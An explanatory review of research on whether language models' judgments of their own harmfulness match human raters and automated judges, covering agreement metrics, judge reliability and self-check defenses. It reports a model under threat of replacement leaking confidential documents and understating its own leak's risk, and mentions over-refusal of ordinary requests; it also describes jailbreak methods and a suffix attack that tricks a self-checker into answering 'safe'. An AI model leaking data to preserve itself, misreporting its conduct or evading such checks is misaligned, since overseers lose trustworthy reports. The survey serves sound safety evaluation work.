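# Do language models' assessments of their own harmfulness agree with outside judges?

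## What is a self-assessment of harm, and how is its agreement with a judge measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce harmful output. The people who run a model can ask it whether its output was harmful, but its answer can be badly wrong. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated company mailbox in which an assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its own leak 0 out of 10 for risk. It rated the same leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation that didn't show who was responsible.

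The same can happen with ordinary written answers. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) got 50 harmful answers from GPT 3.5, an OpenAI model, then gave each one back to GPT 3.5 and asked whether it was harmful. With the better of two prompt layouts, GPT 3.5 still marked one of the 50 as harmless.

A self-assessment is any answer a model gives about the harmfulness of its own outputs, behaviour or character. Developers already rely on such answers. Coding agents review their own changes before anyone merges them, and assistants that use tools decide whether their next step is safe. Whether this reliance is wise depends on how often the model's assessment matches that of an outside judge, meaning any other person or system that rates the same output.

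After a language model has learned to produce fluent text, its developers give it safety training, which teaches it to help with ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. A refusal can be partial, as when the model declines the request but offers something milder. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model give a response it would normally refuse to give. Some jailbreaks hide the request in a story or a coding exercise, while others add a string of characters that an optimisation program has found. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it can accidentally damage safety training. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

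### Four different questions

Researchers use the term "self-assessment" for at least four different questions they ask models, and a model that answers one correctly may get another wrong.

The most direct form of self-assessment is to have a model rate a response it has already given. Phute and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question, "Does the following text contain harmful content", in a new conversation where it could not see that it had written the text. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, instead told the model that the response was its own and asked what score from 1 to 5 an independent evaluator would give it.

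A model can also judge a request, separately from any answer to it. The request is the user's text, so the verdict becomes a self-assessment only when someone uses it to predict what the model will do, and that prediction is unreliable. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) gave models jailbreak prompts once to classify and once to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, could identify a jailbreak prompt as harmful and still write the harmful response when it received the same prompt as a user's message.

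Predicting one's own behaviour is a different task, because the answer has to be about the model rather than the text. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models forecast whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, from plain educational questions to clearly harmful demands, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent each request in a fresh context and recorded whether the model refused. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models for rates instead of single outcomes, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user pushed back. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", because a model could forecast its own behaviour fairly well just by describing how AI assistants usually behave.

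In other self-assessments, the model judges what kind of system it is. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, had models place themselves between opposites such as harmless and harmful, or good and evil. Depending on the test, the models chose a word, gave a number, marked a point on a rating scale or, less directly, answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits. Weckauff and colleagues described two AI systems, one clearly aligned (it behaves as its developers intend) and one clearly misaligned, and asked which the model more closely resembled.

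The right comparison depends on what the model is asked to assess. Its rating of a response should be compared with a judge's verdict on that same response, and its verdict on a request with a label on that request. A forecast of refusal has to be checked against what the model then did, so it can be perfectly accurate and still carry no information about harm. For example, a model that wrongly refuses a chemistry student's request, and predicts that it will, has made an accurate forecast. A general self-description doesn't correspond to any single response, so researchers compare it with the model's average behaviour over hundreds of prompts.

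One of the models that Weckauff and colleagues built shows that a model can be right about its general character but underestimate the harm in its individual responses. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, an openly available Chinese model, on risky financial advice, after which it gave harmful responses across a wide range of topics. Asked which of the two systems it resembled, it correctly chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of runs. But when the researchers showed it its own harmful responses and the judge's scoring rubric, it predicted lower harm scores than the judge had given. It also predicted scores that were too high for its harmless responses, so both errors may come from a general tendency to predict scores near the middle of the scale.

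### Who the outside judges are

A human rater judges the response using written guidelines. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), human raters sorted responses into refusals, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. Such guidelines tend to change as raters meet hard cases. The first round of labeling in that study prompted a new line in the guidelines, which applied only to the two later rounds.

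Human rating is slow, so large experiments mostly use programs instead. A harmfulness classifier is a model trained specifically to label responses as harmful or harmless. Many classifiers, such as LlamaGuard, are language models with extra training, but *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also describes one built on RoBERTa, a much smaller and older text model. A classifier's criteria for harm come from its training examples, so a user cannot simply read or edit them.

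An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with a rubric, so its definition of harm is in the prompt. Weckauff and colleagues used GPT-4o mini with a scale from 1 (entirely harmless) to 5 (severely harmful) and counted anything above 3 as harmful. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2, which returns one word, SAFE or HARMFUL, and checked it against 624 responses that the researchers had labelled themselves. The same paper used a separate judge for refusals, which reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a response, so it could miss compliance that comes after a long refusal.

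Ding and colleagues also report a cruder figure, a version of the attack success rate (the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful response). They count an attack as successful if the response contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Because a phrase list can only detect refusals, they add a harm score from GPT-4o.

Some judges are more independent of the model being assessed than others. Vaugrante and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and its two smaller variants. A blind spot in the original model could therefore affect both the self-assessments and the grades, making them agree even where both are wrong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement between a model's self-report and an LLM judge's ratings is not evidence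 that either tracks human judgment. Human raters and classifiers also make errors, which limits how much disagreement with them can prove.

### Harmful, or merely compliant?

A response can comply with a harmful request without doing harm. Yang and colleagues call a response harmful only if at least one passage in it meets three conditions. The passage must be unsafe, meaning that its intent or likely effect is dangerous, toxic, unethical or illegal. It must address the request. It must also be useful, meaning that it gives sound help that could achieve the request's goal. Such a passage makes the response harmful even if warnings surround it, because an attacker can ignore the warnings.

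Their example is a request for advice on stealing a neighbour's puppy. One reply cheerfully promises a step-by-step guide but doesn't give one, so it complies without helping anyone. The distinction between complying and helping is evidently hard to apply. An LLM judge with a widely used prompt gave the empty promise 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its instructions were to treat bare affirmations as safe. It gave a real account of how pet thieves work 0.667.

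Other researchers define harmful responses differently. Under the rubric in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, the judge considers only the information the response supplies, not the intent of the request, and counts partial help as harmful if somebody could act on it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* counts both harmful and non-harmful compliance as a sign of vulnerability, so its rates measure failures to refuse more than harm. The five-point rubric of Weckauff and colleagues covers responses that endorse or normalise discrimination, even if they are of no practical use to anyone.

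The model under assessment may also be given a definition of harm. Phute and colleagues gave none and relied on whatever the model had learned about the word "harmful", while Weckauff and colleagues gave it the same rubric as the judge. Without a shared rubric, a model that answers "no" when the judge finds harm may have missed the harm or used a different definition. A shared rubric makes the second explanation much less likely, but two readers can still apply one rubric differently.

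### Agreement on yes-or-no verdicts

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 responses, a judge finds 100 harmful. The model that wrote the responses flags 40 as harmful, and the judge agrees on 30 of those.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Model: harmless | 70 | 890 | 960 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model and the judge give the same verdict on 30 + 890 = 920 responses, so accuracy is 92%. But a model that never flagged anything would reach 90%. When harm is rare, accuracy mostly reflects agreement on the harmless responses.

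Precision and recall leave out the majority of responses, which are harmless and which the model doesn't flag. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the model flags. A true positive is a harmful response that the model flags, a false positive is a harmless one that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it doesn't flag.

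precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 30 / (30 + 70) = 30%

The model is usually right when it flags a response as harmful, but it misses 70 of the 100 harmful responses. Some papers, including *LLM Self Defense*, report recall as the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the model wrongly flags, here 10 out of 900, or about 1%.

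Cohen's kappa keeps all four cells of the table but subtracts the agreement that would arise by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model and judge labeled responses independently, each at its usual rate. The model flags 4% of responses and the judge flags 10%. By chance, both would choose "harmful" in 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004 of cases and "harmless" in 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864, so pₑ = 0.868. Kappa is therefore 0.052 / 0.132, or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model that never flags anything scores 0.

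Precision and kappa both depend on how common harm is in the sample, and test samples are rarely typical. Phute and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and benign answers. With the better prompt layout, Meta's Llama 2 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the benign ones, so roughly 92% of the answers it flagged were harmful. If only one response in ten were harmful, the same rates would produce 98 correct flags and 81 false ones per 1,000 responses, a precision of about 55%. At one harmful response in a hundred, precision would drop to about 10%. The share of harm in everyday traffic is presumably closer to 1% than to the 50% in the test sample. The two rates might also be different in everyday traffic, because the researchers picked out plainly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand.

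### Agreement on graded ratings

When the model and the judge both rate harm on a scale, researchers often report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. They convert each side's ratings into a ranking from least to most harmful and compare only the order. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Order is not everything, as a second invented example shows. A model rates three of its responses 1, 2 and 3, and a judge using the same five-point scale rates them 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is perfect. Yet every self-rating is two points too low, and if a rating of 4 or more counts as harmful, the judge flags two of the three responses and the model flags none. Mean signed error picks up the gap:

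mean signed error = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − jᵢ)

where sᵢ is the model's rating of item i, jᵢ is the judge's rating or the measured value, and n is the number of items. In the example it is (−2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −2, and the minus sign indicates understatement. Blandfort and Pawar report the measure next to an ordinary correlation. When they gave models only a description of the situation, the rates that models reported for themselves averaged 0.19 below the measured ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

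Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a mean. If a model gives 3 to both a harmless response that the judge scores 1 and a very harmful one that the judge scores 5, its mean signed error is zero. Weckauff and colleagues therefore computed the error separately for responses at each level of harm, which showed that self-assessments were pulled towards the middle of the scale.

The contrast between order and level also appears in real data. Vaugrante and colleagues compared judged harmfulness with self-description across 15 models and found a high rank correlation of 0.79. Some of these models had learned wrong answers to trivia questions, become broadly harmful, and then been retrained on correct answers. The retrained models averaged 0.43 for judged harm and 0.14 for self-rated harm, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference of 0.29 is not a reliable measure of understatement, because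 the judged figure comes from the worst of ten responses to each question, while the self-rating is an average over four question formats. The ordering of the models is the safer result, but it concerns whole models and could be good even if verdicts on single responses were poor.

### Calibration

Some self-assessments come with a confidence attached. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove right: of all the verdicts a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that was right, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

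ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Group k contains nₖ of the n verdicts, with a share accₖ correct and an average confidence confₖ. The best possible score is zero. In Gondil's experiment, scores for the models' forecasts of their own refusals ranged from 0.017 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.216 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so their stated confidence was off by about 2 and 22 percentage points respectively. Confidence given on a five-point scale must be converted into percentages before the score can be computed, and the result depends somewhat on the conversion. Gondil also uses measures from signal detection theory, which separate a model's ability to distinguish two cases from its tendency to favour one answer.

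A model can be well calibrated without detecting any harmful responses. In the invented sample of 1,000 responses, a model could answer "harmless, 90% sure" every time. It would be right 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error would be zero, but it would miss all 100 harmful responses.

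## How far do human raters and classifiers agree with each other?

Human raters agree with each other fairly well about harmful responses, and the best automated judges agree with people about as closely as people do. But agreement drops sharply on borderline responses, and some automated judges miss most of the harm that people find. When a judge is wrong about a response, a study of self-assessment counts the model's correct assessment as a mistake.

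### Agreement between people

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two LLM judges, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, scored the same balanced sample of 80 examples from 1 to 5. When the researchers reduced the scores for final responses to safe or unsafe, the average kappa was 0.68 between two people and 0.74 between a person and an LLM judge. With only 80 examples, that gap may be due to chance. People agreed less about the reasoning that models write before they answer, with a kappa of 0.62. A self-assessment that reached a kappa of 0.7 with a human rater on final responses would agree with that rater about as well as a second person does.

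Studies with several raters often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works for any number of raters and for graded scales. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), alpha was 0.80 across the outputs of four models. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o's outputs and 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. One possible reason for the lower figure is that when nearly all of a model's outputs get similar ratings, a few disagreements are enough to produce a low score on a chance-corrected measure.

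Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied why people's ratings differ in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, using a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations. They fitted a short set of readable rules to each person's ratings and compared each set with rules fitted to safety experts' ratings.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, when the question was about the model's reply. Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions. When a model changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, the experts called the reply safe but some raters did not. Still other disagreements seem to reflect different values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the model answered warmly and moved on to Mount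 Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding or a gap, but they can't settle a difference in values. Majority voting, the usual remedy, hides both the disagreement and its cause, because a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous verdict.

People also agree more on some questions than others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports agreement by question, though for online comments rather than model responses. Human alpha was 0.81 on how respectful a comment was, but only 0.55 on whether it dehumanised its target. Nine language models agreed with each other more closely than the people did on nine of the ten questions, though this doesn't show that the models' ratings were accurate.

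### Automated judges against human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automated judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority verdict as correct. The judges were HarmBench's harmfulness classifier and three small, openly available language models given a short rubric.

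The classifier caught nearly all the harm, with a recall of 0.974, but its precision was 0.835, so about one in six of its flags was a false alarm. The LLM judges missed far more of the harm. Their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, and their precision from 0.81 to 0.94.

Gao doesn't print the full tables of verdicts, but they can be rebuilt. Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 responses with a recall of 0.174, so there must have been about 47 / 0.174 = 270 harmful responses. The other two LLM judges' figures give almost the same total. The remaining counts follow from each judge's precision and recall, to within a response or two.

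| Judge | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 7 | 52 | 274 | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 95 | 41 | 285 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 223 | 3 | 323 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 254 | 2 | 324 | 0.06 |

The classifier agreed with the human majority on 90.1% of responses. Chance agreement would be 49.7%, so kappa is 0.404 / 0.503, or about 0.80. Qwen2.5-7B agreed on 62.1%, with 53.9% expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.082 / 0.461, or about 0.18. Its accuracy of 62% is not far above the 55% that a judge would get by never flagging anything.

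These differences would change the main result of any study that used the judges. People found harm in 45% of the responses. For the same responses, the attack success rate would be 53% using the classifier and 3% using Qwen2.5-3B. Gao also found that adding harmless text around a harmful response could flip a judge's verdict, and that the LLM judges were far more vulnerable than the classifier.

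The comparison probably favors the classifier, because HarmBench built this set of responses to validate that classifier. It may also understate how well the LLM judges can perform, because Gao did not tune their prompts and ran them all in a compressed form that fits on one cheap graphics card.

A second test of Qwen2.5-7B suggests that its error rate depends heavily on the set-up. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave the model about 1,400 items from seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful. It missed 26% of the harmful items, compared with 83% in Gao's test. Hu used a different prompt, and many of the items were user requests or short statements rather than responses to jailbreaks. An error rate measured with one prompt and sample may therefore not hold in another study.

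LLM judges can also do better than those Gao tested. To check the datasets' labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 of the items under each dataset's own policy. Their kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87. Both models are much stronger than the ones Gao tested, and they had a written policy to apply.

LLM judges have done less well on responses that only look harmful. Yang and colleagues, who count a response as harmful only if it gives useful help, tested nearly 20 metrics and judges on whether they ranked harmful responses above harmless ones. The best scored 0.823 out of 1. ROUGE and METEOR, two old measures that count the words a response shares with a reference answer, did better than the LLM judges. But both need a harmful reference answer for every request, which someone checking live responses would not have.

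### Why judges do well in some studies and badly in others

The bleakest results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with several kinds of jailbreak and with plain harmful requests, then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

The main comparison used a balanced sample, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was barely better (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with human raters on 90% of responses in Gao's test, was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests. It was right on 58% of responses from a larger model, Google's Gemma 27B.

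Changing JailJudge's threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, it scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

Accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the kind of harm. These factors interacted, so no single attack was the hardest to judge for every model. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge than larger models'. Some requests were much harder to judge than others, and when the researchers kept only the 41 easiest of their 100 requests, average accuracy rose to 70%.

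A judge's errors can reverse a comparison between attacks. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps whichever response a judge rates as most harmful. This gives it many chances to produce a harmless response that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for these false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

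However, this sample was unusually hard to judge. Most attacks fail, and paying people to label thousands of refusals would have been wasteful, so the researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the easy cases and left a mix of harmful responses and ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

The paper describes this sample as 78% harmful, but it appears to have swapped the percentages. It counts 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, so 22% were harmful. It also reports that the number of responses falls at each step from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), in which case the three levels that count as harmful can't hold more than 60% of the sample. Going by the counts, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms.

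Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *IndicSafeEval*. They used persuasive jailbreaks in four Indian languages, had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the responses, and had people rate a random 100 in each language. For judgments of whether a response was safe or unsafe, kappa ranged from 0.81 for Marathi to 1.00 for Punjabi.

A random sample contains many easy cases. For one of the models, Sarvam-M, the judge gave 70% of responses one of the two most harmful scores, 19% the safest score, and only about 11% a score in between.

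The share of easy cases in a test can greatly affect a judge's scores. In an invented example, a judge has an accuracy of 57% and a kappa of 0.14 on 200 hard responses, half of them harmful. Adding 800 plain refusals, all of which the judge correctly passes, raises its accuracy to 91% and its kappa to 0.52, though it is no better at the hard cases.

Sampling is probably the main reason the two studies disagree, but they also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general model, while the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are specialised for safety. Mondal and colleagues also gave their raters and their judge the same policy and scoring guide.

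Even the close agreement between the judge and the human raters depended on the cutoff score. Their Punjabi verdicts matched perfectly when scores of 3 and above counted as unsafe. When only scores of 4 and 5 counted as successful jailbreaks, the judge found 72 and the human raters 68, and the judge's count was higher in all four languages.

Skewed samples can also make a judge look worse on one measure than on another. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an LLM judge with two experts on replies from a simulated mental health counsellor. The judge agreed with one expert on 87% of the replies, but kappa was only 0.33. The published figures are consistent with the expert rating 82 of 91 replies harmful, and the judge flagging 75 of those 82 but recognising only 4 of the 9 harmless replies. Agreement was high because nearly all the replies were harmful, and the sample had too few harmless replies to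 show much about how well the judge recognises them.

### Some kinds of harm are harder to judge

LLM judges do best when the harm is explicit. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges two sets of responses by GPT-4o mini. One set had 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other had 56 responses to requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

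Agreement between the judges (alpha) on whether the response was safe was 0.60 for the violence set and −0.04 for the advice set, which is no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, and the reason given in its explanations was that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges were more lenient. This looks more like a disagreement about policy than a misreading of the text.

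Some of the inconsistency is harder to justify. One response stated a person's likely credit score without warning that the figure might be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the English version safe but a Hindi translation unsafe, and cited the missing warning only for the translation.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results measure the judges' consistency, not their accuracy. But the judges disagreed on about 26% of pairwise comparisons in the advice set. If there is a right answer, one of the two judges must be wrong whenever they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, so their average error rate is at least half that, or 13%.

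In studies with human labels, agreement also varies by kind of harm, though less widely. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a separate benchmark from *IndicSafeEval*, GPT-4o's kappa with human raters was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. Agreement can vary more within a single subject. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three LLM judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their overall kappa with the human consensus was between 0.56 and 0.75, but on individual criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

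Harmfulness classifiers are also limited by the particular list of harms each one was trained to detect. In Hu's test, Google's ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were harms it wasn't trained to catch.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch between classifiers. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but their kappas with ShieldGemma were only 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, but more about explosives and chemical weapons. A model whose self-assessments matched ShieldGemma's verdicts on financial crime would probably miss a lot of harm.

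### Can a judge's confidence reveal its mistakes?

If judges were unsure when they were wrong, researchers could send the doubtful cases to people and trust the rest. A judge's confidence does help identify its errors, but more in some cases than in others.

Hu measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen verdict. All six general models in the main test were overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on harmful items, with an expected calibration error of 0.03, but its error on harmless items was 0.73 because it confidently flagged most of them as harmful. Specialised classifiers were better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.205 for the general models.

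Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled examples, cut the general models' calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. But it doesn't change any verdicts, so a judge that misses half of the harmful items will still miss them after scaling. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but missed 54% of harmful items.

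Human review of the doubtful cases worked better for some judges than for others. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%, while OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%.

Specialised classifiers can be confidently wrong too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers it tested, but that their confidence was less reliable than their verdicts.

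Reasoning before the verdict can make a classifier's scores less useful. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a classifier that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%. For one that wrote out its reasoning first, 99.8% of scores were practically zero or one, so they couldn't distinguish close calls from obvious ones. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless items, the reasoning classifier kept about a tenth of its recall.

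### When the model and the judge disagree

When a model calls its own response harmless and a judge calls it harmful, the disagreement alone doesn't show why. The model may have missed the harm, the judge may have wrongly flagged the response, the two may define harm differently, or the response may be one that people would also disagree about.

It does set limits on how often the model is wrong. Let d be the share of responses on which the model and the judge disagree, e the judge's error rate against human labels, and m the model's error rate against the same labels. For yes-or-no verdicts:

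|d − e| ≤ m ≤ d + e

The HarmBench classifier's error rate in Gao's test was about 10%. If a model disagreed with it on 15% of those responses, the model's own error rate would be between 5% and 25%. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate as a judge was 38%, so the same 15% disagreement would put the model's error rate between 23% and 53%. A model that agreed closely with Qwen2.5-7B would therefore often be wrong.

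In Gao's data, a model whose self-assessments matched the human majority on every response would have a kappa of 0.80 with the HarmBench classifier but 0.18 with Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher who had only the second figure might conclude that the model could hardly recognise harm.

A disagreement is more informative if we know which way the judge tends to err. Human raters disagreed with about 17% of the HarmBench classifier's "harmful" verdicts but only about 2% of its "harmless" ones, so its "harmless" verdicts deserve more trust. The opposite is true of Qwen2.5-7B, because the raters disagreed with 41% of its "harmless" verdicts.

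If only one response in ten were harmful, the same error rates would mean that about 60% of the responses flagged by the HarmBench classifier were harmless. A model that rated many of the flagged responses as harmless could easily be right.

Adding more automated judges only partly solves the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had students, experts and three large language models rank responses by harmfulness. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the language models' rankings scored 0.68 to 0.78 when compared with each other, but only 0.44 to 0.57 when compared with the experts' rankings. The students' rankings scored 0.66 against the experts'. The human raters also found more of the responses harmful than the language models did.

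*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar pattern. For some requests, its four judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. When three of them were wrong about a response, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time. A model that assesses itself may make the same errors as an outside judge, particularly if the judge comes from the same model family and favours models from that family. People who check only the cases where the model and the judge disagree will miss the errors they share, so they also need to label some of the cases where the two agree.

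## Can models spot harm in their own responses when asked to check them?

Models can often spot harm in their own responses, but much less reliably than the first studies suggested. In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported that models caught nearly all the harm in their responses. Later tests used better-disguised requests, and in some, the models missed more than half of the responses that counted as harmful.

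### How the check works

The model first answers the user's request as usual. A program then copies the answer into a new prompt, without the rest of the conversation, and adds a question such as "Is this text harmful?" The same model is run on this prompt. If the output is "harmful", the user receives a standard refusal instead of the answer.

The fresh context matters because a jailbreak works by persuading or confusing the model. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that a model shown only its answer no longer sees the attacker's text. The model also can't see that it wrote the answer, which might otherwise make it more lenient. Other developers train a model to check a draft before it finishes the same reply, as in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), but then the jailbreak is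 still in the context.

### The early claims

Phute and colleagues claimed in 2023 that having a model check responses for harm cut attack success to "virtually 0". In their test, GPT 3.5 and Llama 2 each caught 49 of its own 50 harmful responses when the question about harm came after the response. When the question came first, Llama 2 caught 48, but the share of its 50 benign responses that it wrongly flagged rose from 9% to 42%. One of those flagged responses gave instructions for opening a spreadsheet.

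The two models also checked each other's responses, and each identified all 50 of the other's harmful ones. A difference of one response in 50 is too small to show that a model is worse at spotting harm in its own responses than in another model's.

These harmful responses were probably easy to recognise. The researchers labelled them themselves and hand-picked the ones from Llama 2. They obtained them by simple methods, such as using a fictional setting or giving the model a sentence to complete that began "Sure, here is". They couldn't reproduce a stronger attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to the end of the request.

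In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) did get the suffix attack to work. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 safe ones written by GPT-4. Several models checked each other's responses, but only Llama 2 and Vicuna, another small open model, also checked their own. The table shows how often an attack produced a response that got past each checker.

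| Checker, seeing only the response | Llama 2's responses | Vicuna's responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95% |
| The same model | 1% | 0% |
| Azure moderation service | 24% | 56% |
| Perspective moderation service | 22% | 60% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 40% | 86% |

Llama Guard 2, a harmfulness classifier, did better than the moderation services but worse than the self-check. When both the request and the response were checked, 10% of attacks on Llama 2 and 21% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded with Llama Guard 2, compared with 2% and 3% when each model checked itself.

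However, the labels favoured strict checkers. Brown and colleagues labelled any response to a harmful request as harmful if it contained no refusal words, so a classifier was marked wrong when it correctly judged a rambling, useless reply to be harmless. The safe requests were a weak test of false alarms because they covered obviously harmless subjects, such as brewing coffee and playing the ukulele.

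The researchers also found a way around the check. The attacker's suffix normally stays in the request, so a model that checks only the response in a fresh context never sees it. They told the model to end its response with a second suffix, optimised to make the checker answer "safe". Under this attack, Vicuna produced 67 harmful responses and judged all of them safe. Llama 2 produced 23 and judged 21 safe.

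### Some disguises survive into the response

In 2025, Ding and colleagues tested the check against seven kinds of jailbreak, with 50 AdvBench requests for each. Their main results cover three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The appendix labels the text to be checked "user prompt", but the description makes clear that the model assesses its own response.

The check cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 25% for Gemma 2, from 67% to 29% for Qwen2.5 and from 57% to 7% for Llama 3.1. Results differed widely between jailbreaks. Each cell below gives the rate without the check, then with it.

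| Jailbreak | How it disguises the request | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a nonsense suffix | 12% → 0% | 22% → 8% | 22% → 8% |
| AutoDAN | Adds readable text, refined over many rounds | 96% → 2% | 94% → 28% | 60% → 6% |
| PAIR | Has another model reword it | 66% → 28% | 36% → 6% | 24% → 2% |
| ReNeLLM | Hides it in a task, such as filling in a table | 100% → 38% | 100% → 40% | 90% → 8% |
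| DeepInception | Puts it in a story within a story | 96% → 18% | 92% → 26% | 70% → 2% |
| GPTFuzzer | Inserts it into a ready-made jailbreak template | 52% → 2% | 24% → 12% | 30% → 0% |
| CodeAttack | Presents it as code to complete | 96% → 86% | 100% → 82% | 100% → 26% |

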